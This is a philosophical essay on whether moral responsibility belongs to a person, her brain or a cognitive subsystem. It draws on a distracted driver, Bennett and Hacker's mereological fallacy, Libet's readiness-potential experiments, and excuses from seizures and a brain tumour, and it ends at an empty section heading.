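# Person, brain or subsystem: which of them bears moral responsibility?

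## Who or what can be held responsible?

Moral responsibility is the relation to an action that makes it right to praise or blame someone for it. Philosophers have long argued about whether it requires free will, how much a wrongdoer has to know, and which excuses count. They have mostly assumed that the responsible party is a person. But some philosophers and scientists write as if a brain could be at fault, or hold that only the conscious part of a mind can be responsible for what someone does.

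A driver gets home from work and remembers nothing of the road. She spent the whole trip rehearsing an argument with a colleague, and at one junction she went through a red light and a cyclist had to brake hard. In a passage reprinted on the website Futility Closet (2019), the philosopher David Armstrong describes how, after a long stretch at the wheel, one can suddenly "come to" and realise how far one has driven. He says that such a driver does perceive the road, since otherwise the car would be in a ditch, but is not aware of perceiving it at the time. Driving in this state can be less safe. In the simulator experiments of *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013), participants followed a car that braked at random places, and pressed a button when they noticed a pedestrian heading for the road. Drivers who knew the route followed more closely and were slower to notice the pedestrians.

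A driver runs a red light on her way home while her mind is elsewhere. Something still kept the car in its lane and stopped it at the other lights. The driver is the obvious one to blame, but one could instead blame her brain or, more narrowly, the habit system that was steering.

### What responsibility requires

Causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Young children also cause harm before they have the capacities that responsibility requires. The driver's habit system helped cause the car to pass the light, as did the engine, but this causal role alone doesn't make the habit system responsible.

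Most theorists set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The first is control. The agent must have the right sort of control over what they do, and force or coercion removes it. The second is knowledge, called the epistemic condition. The agent must know what they are doing and what moral reasons bear on it. Ignorance can excuse, especially when the person is not at fault for being ignorant. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, puts the two conditions as questions, whether the person was acting freely and whether she was aware of what she was doing. Philosophers usually treat these questions as separate, though some count knowledge as a component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for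 Moral Responsibility*.

English law has considered a version of the driver's case, focusing on control. A lorry driver ran into vehicles on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. The defence was automatism, the plea that one's movements were wholly involuntary, which it attributed to "driving without awareness", a state that long, straight, monotonous roads can bring on. In 1993 the Court of Appeal ruled, according to a law report in The Independent, that a trance-like state with reduced awareness cannot support the plea unless it totally destroys voluntary control. The defence's own expert had accepted that a driver in this state can still steer and will usually return to full awareness when something significant happens. For contrast, a later ruling quoted in *Automatism* (Kopelman, 2022) mentions a driver attacked by a swarm of bees. The 1993 ruling determines when a legal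 defence is available, which is a narrower question than how much blame a driver deserves.

The knowledge condition is harder to settle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes versions of different strengths. A demanding version says that people are blameworthy only if they are aware that their conduct is wrong, all things considered. A weaker one requires only that they believe their conduct has the features that make it wrong, and a third, weaker still, requires only the capacity to become aware of those features. The driver was not aware that she was running a red light but could have been with a moment's attention, so she meets only the third.

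### Bearer and ground

The two conditions concern the facts about the driver that would make blame fitting. Who or what should be blamed is a separate question. The *bearer* of responsibility is the thing that people rightly praise or blame. The *ground* of responsibility is the set of facts about the bearer, such as its control or motives, that make the praise or blame right.

People can agree about what makes someone responsible while disagreeing about who or what is responsible, and the reverse. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped much of the later discussion, tied blame to the attitude an act shows towards other people. We resent an injury inflicted out of contempt in a way that we do not resent the same injury caused by accident. A follower of Strawson might therefore ask whether missing the light showed indifference to cyclists, while a philosopher who cares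 more about control would ask whether the driver was able to look up. They disagree about the ground of responsibility, but both are talking about the driver. Two other people might agree that control is what counts but disagree about whether the woman, her brain or the system working the pedals had it.

The everyday phrase "her brain made her do it" can mean that the brain bears the blame, or that some fact about her brain deprived her of control. In the second case, she is still the only candidate for blame, and the fact about her brain is her excuse. Evidence for the second claim does not by itself support the first.

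### The personal and the sub-personal

The vocabulary for talking about people and their parts comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) separated "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". His example, which Hornsby quotes in *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), was pain. Once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows which bit of her hurts and that this made her react as she did, we have said all we can in the vocabulary of persons. To go further we have to talk about nerves and brains. In the driver's case, "she missed the light because she was thinking about the argument" is a personal-level account. An account of how her visual system handled the light, and why the signal did not interrupt her train of thought, would be sub-personal.

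Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, uses a broken window to show why we have a second level of explanation. We can explain why the window broke by citing an earlier event, such as somebody throwing a stone, or explain why the glass shattered the way it did by citing what it is made of. Everyday explanations of behaviour are mostly of the first kind, with beliefs and desires as the earlier events. Sub-personal psychology gives the second kind by breaking a capacity of the person into simpler capacities and assigning those to subsystems, until the remaining tasks are simple enough for mechanical or biological laws to cover. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard example, Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory. In this model, when someone does a sum in her head, one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds,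 another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates them.

Philosophers disagree about what the personal/sub-personal distinction divides. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson argues that it divides only explanations. Suppose, as many philosophers of mind do, that a person's belief is a computational state of a subsystem. Then a personal explanation that mentions the belief and a sub-personal explanation that mentions the computational state are about the same state, so nobody can sort states into personal and sub-personal ones. On Drayson's view, writers who call early visual processing "sub-personal" are borrowing the word for a different contrast, which Stephen Stich drew in 1978, between states like beliefs, which we can reason with and report, and isolated states like our stored rules of grammar. Confusing the two contrasts can lead to bad arguments.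 Drayson cites one by José Bermúdez that begins by calling all the states in a computational theory of thought "sub-personal", then says that sub-personal states are cut off from conscious self-criticism, and concludes that the theory cannot account for self-criticism. The conclusion doesn't follow, because "sub-personal" changes meaning partway through the argument.

Hornsby agrees that the personal/subpersonal distinction concerns explanation but denies that the contrast between whole and part captures it. A gas and its molecules are also whole and part, but both descriptions are impersonal, and the behaviour of the molecules explains the behaviour of the gas. Hornsby thinks people are different, because showing that an act made sense given someone's reasons is a kind of explanation that talk of mechanisms can't replace. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, applies the distinction to psychological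 items, asking which of them are "me" and which are not, and proposes that the personal ones are those that match the categories of folk psychology. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, instead applies the terms to descriptions, in a deliberately thin sense that assumes no contested theory of the mind, so that rival camps can use them to state their disagreement. Dennett's text doesn't settle the matter. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, points out that his 1969 book confines pain to the personal level but treats a person's real reason for acting as an event in the brain's information processing.

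Blame depends a good deal on whether the distinction between the personal and sub-personal levels divides only explanations, or divides states or things. If it divides only explanations, then "the driver missed the light" and "her attention system failed to register the light" can be two accounts of one failure, and there is no second culprit. If it divides states or things, there may be a real boundary between what belongs to the driver and what merely goes on inside her, and blame might follow that boundary. Dänzer's thin reading leaves both options open. On this reading, the personal level is description of what a person thinks and does, and the sub-personal level is description of the systems that make this possible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some philosophers use "person" to mean a rational, reflective agent who can answer for their actions. Anyone who defines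 the personal level that way, and then argues that responsibility does not extend beyond it, has assumed the conclusion.

### Conscious and automatic processes

A conscious process is one that the person is aware of going through, like working out a detour when a road is closed. An automatic process, such as a habit, runs without the person consciously starting or guiding it. Most of what people do comes without deliberation. Habits are mostly a good thing. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes how they reduce the attention that behaviour needs and free it for other tasks, and how a runner who always goes out after her morning coffee may never stop to consider whether she is in the mood. Habits go wrong when circumstances have changed since they formed. A driver who learned a junction before it had a traffic light, for example, might drive through a red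 light out of habit.

A process may be automatic without being sub-personal. English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house" without knowing the rule they follow, yet it seems right to credit the ordering to the speakers themselves. If awareness is the test of what belongs to a person, the driver's steering was not hers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also considers whether a capacity is properly integrated into the person's behaviour, and by that criterion the steering probably was hers.

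Dual-process theory generalizes the contrast by dividing thinking into two kinds, one fast, automatic and intuitive, the other slow, conscious and reflective. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the names System 1 and System 2 familiar, though many psychologists write "Type 1" and "Type 2", which are less likely to suggest two separate machines in the head. Type 1 processes are usually described as handling much information in parallel and depending on evolutionarily older parts of the brain, and Type 2 processes as taking one step at a time and depending on newer parts. Steering along a known road would be Type 1, and composing the perfect reply to a colleague would be Type 2. Some theorists, including Keith Frankish, identify Type 2 with the personal level. The standard version of the theory does not, because it offers both types as sub-personal explanations of what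 a person thinks.

### Person, brain, subsystem

Holism about agents is the view that only a whole agent, never a part of one, can be responsible. For a holist, only the driver can be responsible, and her habits and wandering attention matter as facts about her. Someone who takes "her brain did it" literally holds her brain responsible. Someone who assigns responsibility to subsystems might blame the habit system, because it was controlling the car. Or they might think that only the conscious system can be responsible for anything, and that since it was busy with the argument, nothing in the car was to blame when the car passed the light.

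None of these follows from the fact that psychology explains people by their parts. The fuel-injection system helps to explain how a car reaches seventy miles an hour, but the car is what does seventy. Attention research offers a closer parallel. On a leading model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sub-personal processes score each possible object of attention by how valuable attending to it would be, and the person attends to whatever scores highest. On this model, the driver's argument with her colleague scored high, and the processes that could have raised the junction's score as she approached it failed to do so. This explains the lapse by the workings of her parts, yet the encyclopedia treats the allocation of attention as something the person does, and asks whether the person is responsible for it.

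Decomposition is compatible with both holism and the stronger claim that responsibility itself can be divided among the parts. Getting from "this subsystem explains the lapse" to "this subsystem is to blame for the lapse" requires the extra premise that the subsystem itself meets the conditions for blame. Anyone who blames the habit system would have to show that it controls the car in the sense that matters for blame, and that it knows, or could know, what a red light is for. The conscious system was not driving, so anyone who blames only that system for what happened at the junction must trace the blame to something it did earlier, such as letting the argument start.

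## Is it a mistake to say that the brain decides?

Blaming the driver's brain for running the red light assumes that a brain can know what a red light means or decide to drive through one. Neuroscientists often write as if brains did such things. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker collected examples in their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Francis Crick writes that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker think such sentences are nonsense rather than merely false. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask whether a brain deserves blame.

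### The mereological fallacy

Mereology is the logic of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker's *mereological fallacy* is the mistake of ascribing to a part of an animal what can only be true of the whole animal. Similarly, an aeroplane flies, but its engines do not. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man thinks with his soul than that his soul thinks. On their account, modern neuroscientists rejected Descartes' immaterial mind but assigned its functions to the brain. The second edition of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2022) extends the criticism to work done since the turn of the century.

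The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Words like "knows" and "decides" apply only to things that could show knowledge or decision in their behaviour.
2. Human beings and other animals can behave in those ways. Brains and parts of brains cannot.
3. So it makes sense to say that a person knows or decides something, and no sense to say it of her brain.
4. The brain is part of the human being, so anyone who says it of the brain is giving the part what belongs to the whole.

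Bennett and Hacker's argument rests mainly on the claim that only something that could show a mental state in its behaviour can have one. This isn't behaviourism, since they allow that someone can be in pain and not show it. The statement that a chair is thinking is neither true nor false, because there is no such thing as a chair behaving thoughtfully. When an animal sees something, the animal, not its brain, moves closer for a better look or runs away. Deciding seems to work the same way. A woman deciding whether to stop at a light can hesitate, slow down, change her mind and explain afterwards why she drove on. Her brain can do none of this, although Bennett and Hacker accept that she couldn't do it without a working brain.

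The objection to saying that the brain decides does not rule out all mental words for parts of the body. A leg can hurt and a head can itch. The mistake is to misapply a predicate. Smit and Hacker acknowledge in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy* that this is not a fallacy in the strict sense of an invalid argument. But it leads people into invalid arguments, such as moving from "her visual system responded to the red light" to "her brain knew the light was red and went anyway".

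If the argument works, the brain can't be blamed, because responsibility requires knowledge and control, and a thing that cannot know or decide anything has neither in the relevant sense. But a holist needs only the weaker claim that "her brain knew" is false, and one can accept that without Bennett and Hacker's theory of which sentences make sense.

### Two replies: Dennett and Searle

Daniel Dennett agrees that a brain does not have beliefs or make decisions in the full sense. But he thinks it is an empirical discovery that parts of brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness justifies extending those words to them. A small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor before she has much idea what a doctor is. Dennett thinks a region of someone's brain can likewise "sort of" believe that a door in front of her is open. Here he is applying his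 *intentional stance*, the policy of treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so helps to predict and explain it. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes applying the stance to the brain as crediting it with simpler and simpler psychological capacities.

Bennett and Hacker answer that the child meets some of the ordinary criteria for belief, since she can say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, whereas a region of cortex meets none. They also doubt that stretching words like "remember" to cover parts of the brain explains anything, because a neuroscientist learns nothing about what the hippocampus does from the claim that it sort of remembers things for a short while.

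I think Bennett and Hacker concede more than they intend. They allow that people could adopt a secondary use of "conscious", on which a brain is conscious whenever it is in the state that goes with the person being conscious, but they see nothing to recommend it. The dispute is then about whether the new use is helpful, which is for neuroscientists to find out, and no longer about whether it makes sense. The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further in *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of *Pieces of Mind* (2018), arguing that the criticism fails by Bennett and Hacker's own standards and that neuroscientists who know of it do not endorse it.

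Dennett's licence to stretch words, however, does little to justify blaming a brain. In *My Brain and I*, Scruton (2014) discusses Dennett's comparison with a thermostat, which responds to information and sometimes makes mistakes, such as heating a room that needed cooling. Scruton partly accepts the comparison, because talking this way doesn't commit anyone to a little conscious person inside the device. But we can also describe the thermostat without mental words. If we described the brain that way, Scruton says, we would be describing something that goes on when people think, and not their thinking. Nobody resents a thermostat for its mistakes, and someone who says that the driver's visual system "misjudged" the junction in the same sense has not yet said anything about fault.

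John Searle replies that consciousness is literally a feature of the brain, and that saying so is not a mistake about parts and wholes, because the brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person. Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is certainly part of the human being. They admit that "part of the person" sounds odd, but attribute this to "person" being what John Locke called a forensic term, one that picks out human beings as moral agents and leaves aside their bodily features. They compare the brain to London, which was part of the United Kingdom but did not belong to the European Union, although the United Kingdom then did.

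Searle also says that a pain in the foot is really in the brain, which forms an image of the body and places the pain within that image. People with a missing foot may still feel pain there. According to Cognitive Philosophy's *Book Review*, Searle argues that if this pain were not in the brain, we would have to say it was under the bedsheet, where no part of the person is. Bennett and Hacker reply that a pain is where the sufferer sincerely says it is, and that when someone breaks a leg, it is the leg that hurts.

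Bennett and Hacker could lose the argument about pain and still keep their position, because they separate the question of where a mental event happens from the question of who or what undergoes it. Even if every event that matters to the driver's lapse took place inside her skull, it could still be the driver who failed to notice the light. According to *Do Brains Think?*, Searle asks neuroscience for causally sufficient conditions for consciousness, whereas Bennett and Hacker speak only of necessary ones. But even a full list of sufficient conditions wouldn't make the brain, rather than the person, the thing that is conscious. Similarly, what goes on in an aeroplane's engines, wings and fuel lines may be sufficient for flight, but it is the aeroplane that flies.

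### "My brain knew before I did"

Some talk about brains is mistaken whether or not Bennett and Hacker are right about sense and nonsense. In *Me & My Brain*, Mudrik and Maoz (2014) describe the *double-subject fallacy*, which is to treat the brain and the whole person as two independent subjects. These subjects can supposedly be in different psychological states at the same time and even interact, as in their example "my brain knew before I did". Mudrik and Maoz found such writing in prominent journal articles as well as popular books, and they take it to show that neuroscientists who reject Descartes' dualism still have dualist intuitions. In a review of the popular book *Welcome to Your Brain*, Mudrik attributes the same habit to the book's friendly everyday style.

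The double-subject fallacy and the mereological fallacy often occur together, but one can commit either without the other. "My brain decided to stop" says that a brain did something Bennett and Hacker think only a person can do, but it mentions one decision and one decider. "My brain decided to stop before I did" has two deciders, and even someone who thinks brains decide things should object to it. If I am my brain, it means that I decided before I decided, and if my brain is the part of me I decide with, there was still only one decision. The second subject matters for blame because it can be blamed instead of the person. In *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019) tested whether such wording changes how guilty people judge someone to be, but their first positive result did not replicate.

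The usual evidence for "my brain knew before I did" is an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements and shows up when researchers average recordings of many of them. For spontaneous movements, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, while participants reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before. Libet and colleagues wrote that the brain "decides" to start the act before the person is aware of any decision. They put the verb in quotation marks, a caution that others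 have dropped.

The finding can be described without treating the brain as a second subject. Electrical activity over a participant's motor areas started to build up about a third of a second before the time she gave for feeling an urge to move. These are two facts about one participant, and neither is knowledge that her brain had and she lacked. The timings alone cannot show whether the build-up amounts to a decision.

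In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene gave a reason to think that a rise in brain activity before a movement does not show that the brain has already decided to move. Activity in the brain constantly drifts up and down. In their model, the instruction to move at some point, with no particular reason to move now, pushes this activity part of the way towards a threshold, and the movement starts when a random fluctuation carries it the rest of the way. When researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement, they select only stretches in which the activity crossed the threshold. The average of those stretches rises smoothly from well before the movement, although nothing had yet settled that the movement would happen. Similarly, if you averaged a river's levels in the hours before each flood, you would see a steady rise, even though on many other days the river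 rose just as much and went down again.

They tested the model by interrupting participants with a click at unpredictable moments and asking them to respond as fast as they could. Responses should be quick if activity was already near the threshold when the click came. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up, even though the participants could not have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict. Researchers still argue about how much of the readiness potential this explains. But the reinterpretation weakens the claim that "my brain knew", because if it is right, there may have been nothing to know half a second before the movement.

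But suppose Libet was right that actions start unconsciously. Schlosser points out in *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility* that the evidence concerns consciousness just before and during a movement, and that responsibility can't require a person to be exercising conscious control at that moment. Someone who forgets to signal before overtaking, and causes a crash, was not consciously controlling the omission and may still be fully responsible for it. A more plausible condition is that she was able to exercise such control at the time. Libet's timings don't show that his participants lacked this ability, and they had consciously agreed to spend the session flexing their fingers. The experiment therefore bears at most on the ground of responsibility, meaning the kind of control a person has, and leaves the person as the only bearer of that responsibility.

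### Does psychology need a separate level for persons?

Restating Libet's finding as two facts about one participant might suggest that she, with her urges and reasons, is on one level and the electrical activity is on a level below. Hornsby defends something like this, arguing that mental causation is visible only at the personal level. Robert Rupert thinks there is no such level. Drayson, as described earlier, treated the personal and sub-personal as two styles of explanation, but in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level* Rupert denies that the distinction is worth keeping even in that form. He advises philosophers who want to respect the science to stop using it.

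In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert criticizes the view that we learn what people do (perceive, remember, decide) from common sense, introspection and conceptual analysis, and that cognitive science then finds the underlying mechanisms. Rupert objects that cognitive science does not work this way. Cognitive scientists try to model replicable data, and Rupert has found no case in which they rejected an otherwise better model because it fitted badly with armchair claims about persons. Their models include whatever turns out to be useful. Models of consciousness, for example, place the global workspace, the system that makes information available across the brain, alongside unconscious sensory processing. In principle, a personal level could emerge if a wide range of models showed a sharp and explanatory difference between two families of states, but Rupert doubts that it will.

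One of Rupert's case studies is a variation on Libet's experiment, which Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham published in 2007. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face, pressed a button with the left index finger whenever they chose, and then moved the dot to where it had been either when they formed the intention or when they pressed. On some trials, the experimenters applied a magnetic pulse to the brain after the press. When the pulse reached an area involved in preparing movements, participants placed their intention earlier than they otherwise did. If an event after the action can change the reported time of the intention, then the experience of intending may not have been complete when the action began. Rupert does not treat this result as definitive, but he finds it significant that a paper with "experienced", "intention" and "action" in its title explains its data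 by the interaction of states that are all on a par, with no special level for the person.

Someone who drops the personal level can still accept persons, beliefs and conscious experience. Rupert expects good models to include some of these, though not on a separate level. A human body has a height and an arm does not, but we don't infer from this that bodies exist on a higher level of reality than arms.

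Rupert lists responsibility, along with obligation, praise and blame, among the things philosophers usually place at the personal level, and observes that normative properties play no role in current cognitive models. I don't think giving up the personal level would mean giving up blame. A bearer of responsibility has to be the right sort of thing, but it doesn't need a distinct personal level. Experimenters already count participants and track the same ones from trial to trial. Rupert says this commits them only to organisms, but organisms are enough. The driver is an organism, and a model of her attention would not be enough to settle whether she ought to have seen the light.

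If Rupert is right that there is no separate level for persons, no one can dismiss a discovery about the driver's attention system on the ground that it belongs to a different level from her blame. Stressing a pronoun, as in "*I* see the tree, my visual cortex doesn't", doesn't settle who did what either, because we can describe the same event in both ways. We can say that certain cells in Joe's retina are firing, or that Joe is in the state of having those cells fire, which makes the firing a state of the whole man. Bennett and Hacker insist that their whole-part principle is different from Dennett's two levels, so Rupert's attack on levels doesn't refute it. But the attack does count against their confidence that examining how we use words can settle the matter.

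### If I am my brain

In its headline about a study of how the brain adapts to lying, CNN said that lying may be your brain's fault. Richard Gunderman objected in The Conversation that the fault lies with the person the brain belongs to. In *You Are Your Brain, So Don't Blame Your Brain*, Neuroskeptic (2016) agreed that it makes no sense to blame the brain but rejected Gunderman's reason, arguing that there is no person apart from the brain. If I am my brain, then my brain's responsibility is mine, and I cannot shift the blame to it.

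The argument is valid, because if two names pick out one thing, whatever is true under one name is true under the other. The doubtful premise is that a person is their brain. Neuroskeptic infers this from the claim that every human thought and action happens in the brain, but, as with Searle's pains, that shows only where the events are. Bennett and Hacker object that if we were strictly our brains, a man who weighs 160 pounds would weigh three, stand seven inches tall, and have no brain, since brains do not have brains.

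One could claim only that I am my brain as far as my mental life goes. That is more sensible, but it is no longer an identity, so the logical argument no longer applies. The reply doesn't need that argument, though. If my brain is only the part of me that I think with, "my brain did it" is about as good a defence as a pickpocket's "my hand did it". Blame could pass from me to my brain only if my brain met the conditions for blame in its own right and I did not.

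Even the strict version of the identity reply rules out blaming only my whole brain instead of me, not my amygdala or my habit system, because I am not identical to either of those. The reply also has no bearing on excuses. A person who is identical to her brain can still have a diseased one, and whether the disease excuses her depends on her control, which the next section discusses.

### Animal, conscious part or complex

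What a person is affects what "her brain did it" could mean. The simplest view is *animalism*, which holds that each of us is a human animal. On this view, the driver is the whole organism in the car seat, her brain and habits are parts or features of her, and the organism bears the responsibility.

Jeff McMahan argues that a human organism is conscious only because it has a conscious part, and that we are that part. Derek Parfit holds a similar view and says that we are not animals at all. McGee (2016) sets out and contests their arguments in *We Are Human Beings*. McMahan's main real-life evidence is a pair of conjoined twins, Abigail and Brittany Hensel, who have two heads on what looks like one body. He counts two persons and one organism, and concludes that a person can't be an organism. McGee replies that McMahan has confused the organism with the trunk. The twins have two spines, two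 hearts and two stomachs, and each controls one side of the body. These facts would also fit two organisms that have not fully separated, much as a bar of chocolate contains distinct squares before anyone breaks them off.

McMahan's other argument is a thought experiment. An accident destroys your body but not your brain, and your twin's brain but not his body. Surgeons put your brain into your twin's body. McMahan says most people think the person who wakes up is you. But if you were the organism, you would be dead. McGee calls this a proposal to redefine "person" for a situation our present concept wasn't made for. McMahan's test also runs into trouble if surgeons move only half of your brain and leave the other half working. Both resulting people would have enough of your brain to pass the test, but they can't both be you.

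I think the whole-brain transplant is a harder case for the animalist than McGee does, at least where blame is concerned. Imagine that the driver had hit the cyclist and that the accident with her twin came a week later. The woman who wakes up in the twin's body remembers the junction and the argument with her colleague. On McMahan's view, she owes the cyclist an apology. An animalist apparently has to say that the driver who ran the light is dead and that this woman inherited the memory of it. It seems more natural to hold the woman who woke up to account. McGee would say that we can learn from such cases how we might revise our concepts if the surgery became routine, but not what we are now, which is a fair response, since no such case has ever happened.

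In ordinary life the two views agree that there is one bearer of responsibility per driver, but they disagree about what is part of that bearer. McMahan thinks a person's identity depends on the regions of the brain that make her conscious. If the system that steered the car lies outside those regions, then strictly speaking it is part of the organism the driver lives in, not part of her.

Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that every experience has, such as being unified and having definite borders, and looks for physical systems with matching causal properties. A *complex* is a set of units, such as neurons, whose causal power over itself is as irreducible as possible. Dividing the set would lose some of that power, and adding or removing units would make it less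 unified. The theory identifies the basis of a person's consciousness with the main complex in the brain and treats everything outside it as a background condition.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Only what exists can cause* that only things that exist for themselves, as conscious beings do, exist in the full sense, and that only what exists in that sense can cause anything. On this view, when I raise my hand because I decided to, I am the cause, not my neurons or atoms, and I bear the responsibility. Their theory, integrated information theory, also rules out overlapping conscious complexes, so a brain could not be a second knower alongside the person whose complex it contains. All of this depends on a contested theory, which more than a hundred researchers called pseudoscience in an open letter in 2023. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks neurons can cause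 things.

The view can still be applied to the driver. Rehearsing the argument was a conscious process and so belonged to her complex, while the steering probably ran on background conditions outside it. Even if this means that she didn't run the light, she may still be responsible, because a bearer can be responsible for what something else does. A car's brakes are not part of its owner, but if she has ignored their squealing for a month, she is to blame when they fail. Tononi and colleagues allow for this kind of history, since they hold that freely willed decisions can change who we become and that our responsibilities grow as a result. So even if the driver is only the conscious part of what was sitting in the car, we still have to ask what she could have done about the rest.

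## If the person is responsible, why do seizures and brain tumours excuse?

A holist blames only the driver for running the red light. But hardly anyone would blame her if she had run it during an epileptic seizure, and the reason seems to be a burst of abnormal activity in one part of her, her brain. If a fault in a part can excuse the whole person, the blame seems to have moved from the person to the part. And if blame can move to a seizing cortex, it is hard to see why it couldn't also move to a wandering attention system.

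### Two broken promises

In *My brain made me do it, but does that matter?* (The Conversation, 2014), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares two people who break the same promise. Brian remembers his promise to drive you to the airport but watches a film instead, so you miss your flight. He says his brain made him do it, because his desire to watch the film is lodged in his brain and his neurons do not fire very fast when he thinks of you. Brianna makes the same promise, but a seizure leaves her unable to move.

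Brian is right about the causes, since he would have come if his neurons had been wired differently. But his desires consist of the brain activity that kept him at home, so his plea amounts to saying that he stayed because he wanted to. It also treats Brian and his brain as two agents, which is the double-subject fallacy described earlier. A critic might object that Brian doesn't control when his neurons fire. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that Brian does, without thinking about them. Choosing the film fires the neurons that turn his head towards the screen, and choosing to keep his promise fires the ones that move his hand towards the car keys.

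Sinnott-Armstrong gives two reasons for excusing Brianna. The seizure shows nothing about how much she cares, and she could not have come no matter how much she valued you and her promise. Whether her lack of ill will or her lack of control excuses her, the excuse is a fact about Brianna.

In *From Neuroscience to Law*, Pernu and Elzein (2020) propose, as a minimal condition for blame, that the harm would not have happened if the agent's desires, intentions or decisions had been different. You would have caught your flight if Brian had cared more about you than about the film, but you would have missed it even if Brianna had cared more.

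Sinnott-Armstrong admits that these are the easy cases. Philosophers disagree about tumours, addiction, hypnosis and multiple personality, but there may still be a line even if it is hard to draw.

### The patient with the tumour

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described the best-known of the hard cases in 2003. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, their patient was a 40-year-old Virginia schoolteacher who remembered having no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. In 2000 he started collecting pornography, much of it involving children and adolescents, and later he made advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a rehabilitation programme because he kept asking for sexual favours. The day before his sentencing, he went to an emergency room with a headache, feeling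 suicidal and afraid he would rape his landlady.

A scan showed an egg-sized tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eye socket. After surgeons removed the tumour, his urges faded. He completed a programme for sexual addiction and moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had partly regrown, and after a second operation the urges subsided again.

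This pattern is good evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the tumour changed. Burns thought it might have released urges the man already had. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviewed 64 patients, all but one of them men, whose sexual behaviour towards children followed brain damage or disease. Of the 26 whose earlier sexual interests were documented, only five had shown an interest in children before. Most of the 64 also behaved impulsively in other ways. Joyal concludes that such damage usually weakens restraint in general and does not create a new sexual preference. The schoolteacher, who also propositioned the nurses, fits that description. This matters for blame because we expect people to resist many of their desires, so a new desire would not excuse him by itself. Losing the ability to resist is a better excuse.

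It is uncertain how much of that ability he had lost. According to a 2015 article in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Law & Neuroscience*, he admitted knowing that what he did was wrong, and he had tried to hide it. So he seems to have met the knowledge condition. Hiding it also counts against a total loss of control, since a man who conceals something from his wife is still responding to at least one reason. Burns called him "totally unable to control his impulses", but that was in the hospital, after the conviction. The evidence better supports reducing his blame for the earlier offences than removing it.

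### Where the blame goes

If the tumour reduces the schoolteacher's blame, the tumour does not become blameworthy instead. It cannot recognise reasons or respond to them, so it meets none of the conditions for blame. Nobody resents it or thinks that the surgeons punished it. Sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm, as may be the case when the wind brings a branch down on a parked car.

The holist can therefore say that the tumour excuses the man by weakening one of *his* capacities, the ability to resist his desires. If a torn ligament stops a lifeguard from swimming out to someone in trouble, it excuses her in the same way, and we don't hold the ligament responsible instead.

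This answer also explains why the same brain fault excuses some actions and not others. If the schoolteacher had spent months carefully falsifying his tax returns, his tumour would excuse him only if it had also damaged the capacities he used to do that. A driver who knows she has seizures and drives anyway is to blame if a seizure makes her crash, although she has no control at that moment. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drive. If the blame had passed from her to the seizure, it would be odd for that earlier choice to return it to her.

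Tracing also bears on the schoolteacher's relapse. He knew that a headache together with those urges had meant a tumour the first time, so he now had a reason to ask for a scan. How much he was to blame for not asking at once depends on how much the regrowth had already impaired him.

### Morse and the case of Collera

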